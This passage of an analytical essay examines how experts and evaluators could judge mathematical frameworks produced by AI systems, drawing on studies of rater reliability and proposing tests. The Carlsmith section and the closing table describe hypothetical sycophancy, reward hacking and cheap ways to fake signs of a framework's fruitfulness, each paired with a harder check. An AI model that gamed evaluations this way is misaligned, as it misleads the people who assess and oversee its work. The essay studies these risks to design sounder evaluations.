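In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searched 38 of the families for "instruments", meaning new objects, inequalities or methods of proof. An AI reader went through each family, traced up to three candidates through the proof and searched the literature for earlier versions. Some candidates looked new, such as a code with an unusual kind of noise used in the claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard certain problems are to solve even approximately. The noise rarely changes what an honest decoder reads, but a wide class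 of linear tests detects it. Many other proofs applied an established method in a new setting. Xie identified no new foundational theory on the scale of motives or perfectoid spaces, two frameworks that reorganised parts of geometry and number theory.

This is weaker evidence about AI systems' abilities than it seems. Xie chose families because their problems were famous, which leaves 334 unexamined, and the judgements of novelty are provisional. OpenAI also instructed the model to resolve each problem in full and did not ask it for a framework.

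One instrument has already been useful beyond its original proof. A manuscript on circuits built from AND and OR gates contained a lemma that its own argument used only for circuits three layers deep. Xie combined the lemma with known techniques and claims that, for every fixed depth D of at least 3, any such circuit for the same problem needs at least

2^(c (n log n / log log n)^(1/(D−1)))

gates when the input has n bits and n is large, where c is a positive constant that depends on D. This is fruitfulness in Carnap's sense on a very small scale. The new theorem concerns the same problem as the old one, and its full proof is to appear in a separate paper.

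Liu also describes a case in which Pharos, a group of cooperating AI agents, created a framework to unify two problems. That would be closer to what an evaluator wants to see, but Liu is one of the system's developers.

Mathematicians reacted strongly to the October release, but mostly to its theorems and to how OpenAI published them. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had proved its result on the Riemann zeta function would receive "an instant Fields Medal" (Hindustan Times, *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*). *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Steven Strogatz comparing the improvement in the speed of matrix multiplication to Bob Beamon's record long jump. The Association for Human Mathematics rejected the claim that the release advances mathematics (The Indian Express, *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*). Its members pledge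 not to publish AI-generated mathematical writing, so it would presumably have objected to a good framework too.

Some complaints do bear on how experts would receive an AI system's framework. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), an experienced mathematician calls the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that a journal editor would have put it "straight into the bin". People have to understand a framework to extend it, so bad writing would harm a framework more than it harms a theorem that a computer has checked. An evaluator could also easily mistake a rediscovered framework for a new one. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results OpenAI had announced in August used recent ideas from the literature without properly citing them.

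### How reliable the judges are

If nobody can yet measure the value of a proposed framework directly, the obvious alternative is to ask experts. The best evidence on how consistently experts judge AI systems' ideas concerns ordinary research proposals rather than frameworks. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University took part in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and rated seven ideas from their own fields in each. A language model generated six of the ideas in each round. The seventh was the same human idea both times, but the researchers did not know that it would return.

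The ratings of the repeated idea had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement between the two rounds. On a scale from 0 to 10, one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that their opinion had changed. The average rose by 0.44 points, which could be chance (p = 0.12). The clearest finding is that individual ratings are noisy, so the word "drift" in the title is stronger than the data support.

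Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an automatic evaluator to match the first ratings and let it choose the ideas for the second round. The new ideas seemed better, but the improvement disappeared once Zhang and colleagues allowed for the rise in the rating of the unchanged idea. That correction relies on a single comparison idea per person, but it shows how easily a developer could mistake a change in the judges for progress in the system.

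A much larger study, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tested people and models together. In it, 26 language models proposed hypotheses for the questions addressed by 121,640 recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Of the papers' authors, 6,749 rated the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said whether they would adopt them.

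Scientists rated ideas that resembled their own as less novel but more likely to be true, and were more willing to adopt them. A one-point rise in an idea's rated probability was associated with a rise of 0.31 in willingness to adopt it, compared with 0.12 for novelty. This preference isn't necessarily a bias, since a scientist's own hypothesis may be right, but it would put an unfamiliar framework at an initial disadvantage.

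Language models did worse as judges. Three of them rated the hypotheses on the scientists' scale, and their ratings never correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any of the four questions. Most of their marks fell in the upper middle of the scale. When Bao and colleagues presented pairs of hypotheses and asked which one the scientist had found more novel, every existing automatic method performed at about chance. A model they trained on the scientists' ratings reached 69 per cent in biology and 64 per cent in social science. Human conference reviewers agree about which of two submissions is better 61 per cent of the time, but they were judging whole papers, so the comparison is rough. Gangloff's language-model judge did much better on theorems, though the theorems it ranked best were already part of the canon.

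The models also seldom proposed null hypotheses, which state that there is no effect or no difference. Scientists rarely propose them either, but all 26 models did so even less often. This suggests that a model reviewing a framework is unlikely to raise, without prompting, the possibility that the framework adds nothing, which was the right verdict on many uses of catastrophe theory. The generous marks that the models gave as judges also suggest this. A model might still reject a hypothesis if asked.

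A fixed set of criteria might make judgements more consistent. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, uses Carnap's four requirements to compare six definitions of intelligence, including performance on IQ tests, the ability to maximise rewards, efficiency in learning and the ability to predict. Chen prefers prediction but finds that it does not explain how predictions lead to behaviour and benefits. Chen therefore proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from the predictions, and judges that this definition satisfies the requirements best.

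Chen can score similarity, exactness and simplicity by examining a definition, but writes that its fruitfulness can only be judged in the future, by how many scientific theories connect with it. Chen's comparison therefore uses checks that are possible now, such as whether the definition is testable, and Chen stresses that these only identify definitions that may be fruitful. This is sensible, but it leaves the criterion most relevant to a new framework with a provisional score. Chen also both proposed the winning definition and did the scoring.

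### Research without a check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a related problem in an essay on using AI systems for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge some work by whether a number improves, such as a model's error in predicting text. They judge normal science, in which he includes mathematics, by experiments or formal proof. Conceptual research, such as philosophy and long-range forecasting, can't be tested or proved at the time people have to judge it, so they can only think and argue about it.

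Carlsmith's argument that conceptual research is the hardest to automate safely runs as follows.

1. To get good work from an AI system, its developers must be able to tell good work from bad, both to train it and to notice when it fails.
2. Where evaluation is weak, a system can please its evaluators by playing to their biases (sycophancy) or by cheating on the test (reward hacking). Or they may simply not know what to make of the output.
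3. People disagree persistently about conceptual research and have a poor record of settling their disagreements.
4. People can usually assume that a human colleague is trying to do good work, but they have less reason to assume this of an AI system, so they have to rely more on examining the work.
5. In alignment research a mistake could be catastrophic, and there might be no second attempt.

He defines conceptual research by how people can evaluate it, regardless of how much cleverness it took. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions, so he doesn't count it as conceptual research. A formal framework fits his definition only in part, because a computer can check its theorems, but at first people can only argue about whether the theorems are worth having. Bao and colleagues' results make the second step of his argument more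 worrying, because a system that learned from scientists' approval could do well by repeating their own ideas back to them.

Carlsmith raises several objections to his own pessimism. Philosophers often agree about which work is good even if they disagree about its conclusions. Current models are already fairly good at philosophy, and conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to learn how to evaluate work in other fields, and their methods may transfer. Above all, he thinks AI systems could first automate empirical alignment research, then run many experiments on ways of evaluating the conceptual part.

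The last reply is the most promising, but it is incomplete. When a system points out a missing idea, a reader can usually check that the idea matters, but cannot check a report that nothing is missing in the same way. For a new framework, the missing idea might be a better rival, so a favourable review from an AI system is less useful than a specific criticism from one.

### Four tests that evaluators could run

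One of Carlsmith's proposals is to test judges against known answers. Developers can keep recent results out of a model's training data, or train a separate model only on text from before a certain date, and then see whether people without the relevant expertise can use the model to reach the right answer. He mentions string theory and forecasting as possible subjects. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which a system is given only data about polyhedra and knowledge of linear algebra. It must find two definitions of the Euler characteristic, which for a cube is 8 corners − 12 edges + 6 faces = 2, and connect them. However, if any part of such a system is a general language model, that model has seen Euler's formula many times in training.

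These proposals could be extended to judging frameworks. A developer could train a model on text up to 1955, give it the early papers on Nash equilibrium and on frameworks that came to nothing, and ask which were worth pursuing. The amount of old text would limit how capable the model could be. A model that guessed at random would be right on at least 14 out of 20 frameworks about 6 per cent of the time, so the test needs a long list with many failures, but most failures left little record. The organisers would also have to choose the list without favouring frameworks they remember.

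First Proof already requires contributors to write down, before any system sees their problem, what is new in the solution, its general strategy and how difficult they think the problem was. The project does not do this for frameworks, but the practice could easily be extended to them. The people or systems proposing a framework would name problems it should help solve, predict some consequences, and state what result would make them give it up. Ellis and Silk asked string theorists to state such a result.

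Proposers would naturally name easy targets. First Proof's organisers address a similar difficulty by trying candidate problems on existing models for up to 30 minutes each. They dropped two problems at that stage because the answers were too close to published work. The same filter could remove any target that a current model can reach without the framework. Independent mathematicians could add targets from other fields, since the most valuable uses of past frameworks were often ones their authors did not foresee.

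A direct comparison would give the same solver the same problems with and without the framework. This design is also an inference, though Barkeshli and colleagues have proposed estimating a new theorem's value from its use in proving others. Both versions of the solver must have identical software and computing power, because Abouzaid and colleagues found that the software built around a model can considerably improve its performance in mathematics. The version without the framework should receive a text of equal length on known methods, in case extra text of any kind helps.

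Suppose two versions of a solver, one with the framework and one without, attempt 40 problems. Both solve 15, and neither solves another 12. Of the remaining 13, the version with the framework solves 10 and the other solves 3. Only these 13 show a difference between the versions. If the framework made no difference, each version would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of these problems, and a split of 10 to 3 or better in the framework's favour would happen about 5 per cent of the time. That would be reasonable evidence that the framework helps this solver.

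A negative result on the test would be weaker evidence against a framework than a positive result would be for it. Nash's definition of equilibrium had no general method of calculation at first, and Harsanyi and Selten added to it later. A solver trained on existing mathematics might also use familiar tools better than unfamiliar ones, as a human expert would.

The case for funding a search for rivals is inferred from the theorem of Dawid and colleagues, who do not propose such a search themselves. In the earlier example, where searchers would miss all nine rivals 90 per cent of the time, a failed search raised the theory's probability only from 0.28 to 0.30. If better funding cut the chance of missing them all to 5 per cent, a failed search would raise the probability to 0.85.

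AI systems could make such a search much cheaper, but if every searcher uses the same model, they may all overlook the same possibilities. Bao and colleagues found that models without a reasoning stage gave very similar hypotheses for the same question, while reasoning models varied more. Organisers would do better to use both models and people, and to pay for rivals that they would not otherwise look for. They could estimate how much a search misses by giving the same team an old problem whose rival solutions the team doesn't know, and checking which ones it finds.

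### How a system could manufacture the signs

These tests would lose much of their value if developers trained systems to pass them. Zhang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) asks how qualities such as the unification of theories and the depth of concepts could become signals for a system to learn from. If developers succeeded, systems could more easily produce frameworks that have those qualities but are not fruitful.

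The effect follows from the odds formula for early indicators. In the invented example given with the formula, recovering known results raised a framework's chance of being fruitful from 5 to 32 per cent, because few unfruitful frameworks recovered them. If an AI system revises every draft until it recovers known results, without making any draft more fruitful, all its drafts will pass this test and the chance that any one of them is fruitful will be back at 5 per cent.

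Each of the seven early indicators has its own weakness. The methods in the table are possibilities inferred from how the indicators work, not reports of what any system has done.

| Sign | How a system could produce it cheaply | A check that is harder to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of known results | List the results first and shape the definitions to yield them | Ask for accepted results that the system has not seen |
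| General existence theorem | Weaken the meaning of "solution" until every problem has one | Count how many candidates the definition excludes |
| Unexpected unification | Join two unrelated definitions with "or" | Ask for a theorem that carries a result from one field to the other |
| Novel prediction | "Predict" something that was in the training text | Register the prediction before anyone knows the answer |
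| Method of calculation | Build the answers to the test problems into the definitions | Let outsiders choose the problems afterwards |
| Lack of rivals | Add requirements until only one framework meets them | Let the searchers question the requirements |
| Quick uptake | Run many agents that use and cite the framework | Count only independent users |

An example from game theory illustrates the second row. If an equilibrium were defined as any combination of strategies in which no player gets less than the worst payoff available in the game, every combination would be an equilibrium, and proving that every game has one would take a single line. Nash's theorem was valuable because his definition excludes most combinations, yet every finite game still has at least one equilibrium.

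A system can exploit the way it is scored without intending to deceive. A search program that keeps whatever scores well will find flaws in the score by trial and error, as HR's successors did when their measures rated equality too highly and filled the theories with empty statements. Evaluators can reduce the problem by keeping some criteria secret, changing them between rounds and relying on results that don't yet exist, but these precautions make evaluation slower and more expensive.

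### How much of the wait AI systems could remove

A framework's fruitfulness usually took decades to show because people needed time to prove theorems, find applications and correct mistakes. AI systems could do some of this much faster. OpenAI reports that the average result in its October release took about three hours of computing on the scale of its ChatGPT Pro service, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Xie's extension of the circuit lemma appeared in the same month as the lemma. Barkeshli and colleagues imagine a society of AI systems that set one another problems, prove theorems and record useful concepts. Such a society could do years' worth of work on a framework in weeks.

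The time AI systems could save depends on how much of the wait is for proofs and calculations. Suppose it took thirty years to show that a framework was fruitful, and twenty of those were spent on proofs and calculations. AI systems that worked a hundred times faster would finish that part in about ten weeks, but the whole trial would still take a little over ten years, and even faster systems would hardly shorten it.

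AI systems could have shortened some past delays. A system that compared methods across fields could have found the link between Gallager's decoder and Pearl's message passing in 1988, years before coding theorists did. A system could also have checked each year whether computers had become fast enough for Gallager's codes. Systems like those in First Proof might have shortened the technical work that, according to Myerson, held back Nash equilibrium.

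Better reasoning would not have let engineers build Gallager's decoder in the 1960s, because they lacked the computing power. Computing power also limits AI systems, since a trial with thousands of agents takes machines away from other uses.

Missing data caused other delays. Psychologists discovered the limits of information theory by testing people, and the social applications of catastrophe theory lacked measurements of their control variables. An AI system could have pointed out the missing measurements, but someone would still have had to collect them. More theoretical work also cannot replace direct tests of string theory, and no one can apply a framework to a field that does not exist yet.

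Checking and understanding also take time. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that it could take years for people to validate the October release. Lean can do much of the work of checking a proof, but it doesn't show that a theorem is worth knowing. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argues that an AI-generated text is itself "essentially sterile" and that the contribution to mathematics is what a mathematician produces by engaging with it. That is too strong if one system's lemma can lead another system to a new theorem. But it fairly describes frameworks meant for human use, which is why Barkeshli and colleagues want to track how often people later use the concepts that AI systems discover.

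Institutional interest may be the slowest to change. Faster proofs would probably not have changed the question economists were asking in the 1950s, or AI researchers' habit of avoiding probability. Universities, journals and funders would still have to decide whose results to trust and which frameworks to teach. AI systems could make those decisions harder by producing more frameworks than anyone can read. Quick and varied trials could give people a reason to look at one framework before the others, provided that whoever runs the trials has no stake in the result.
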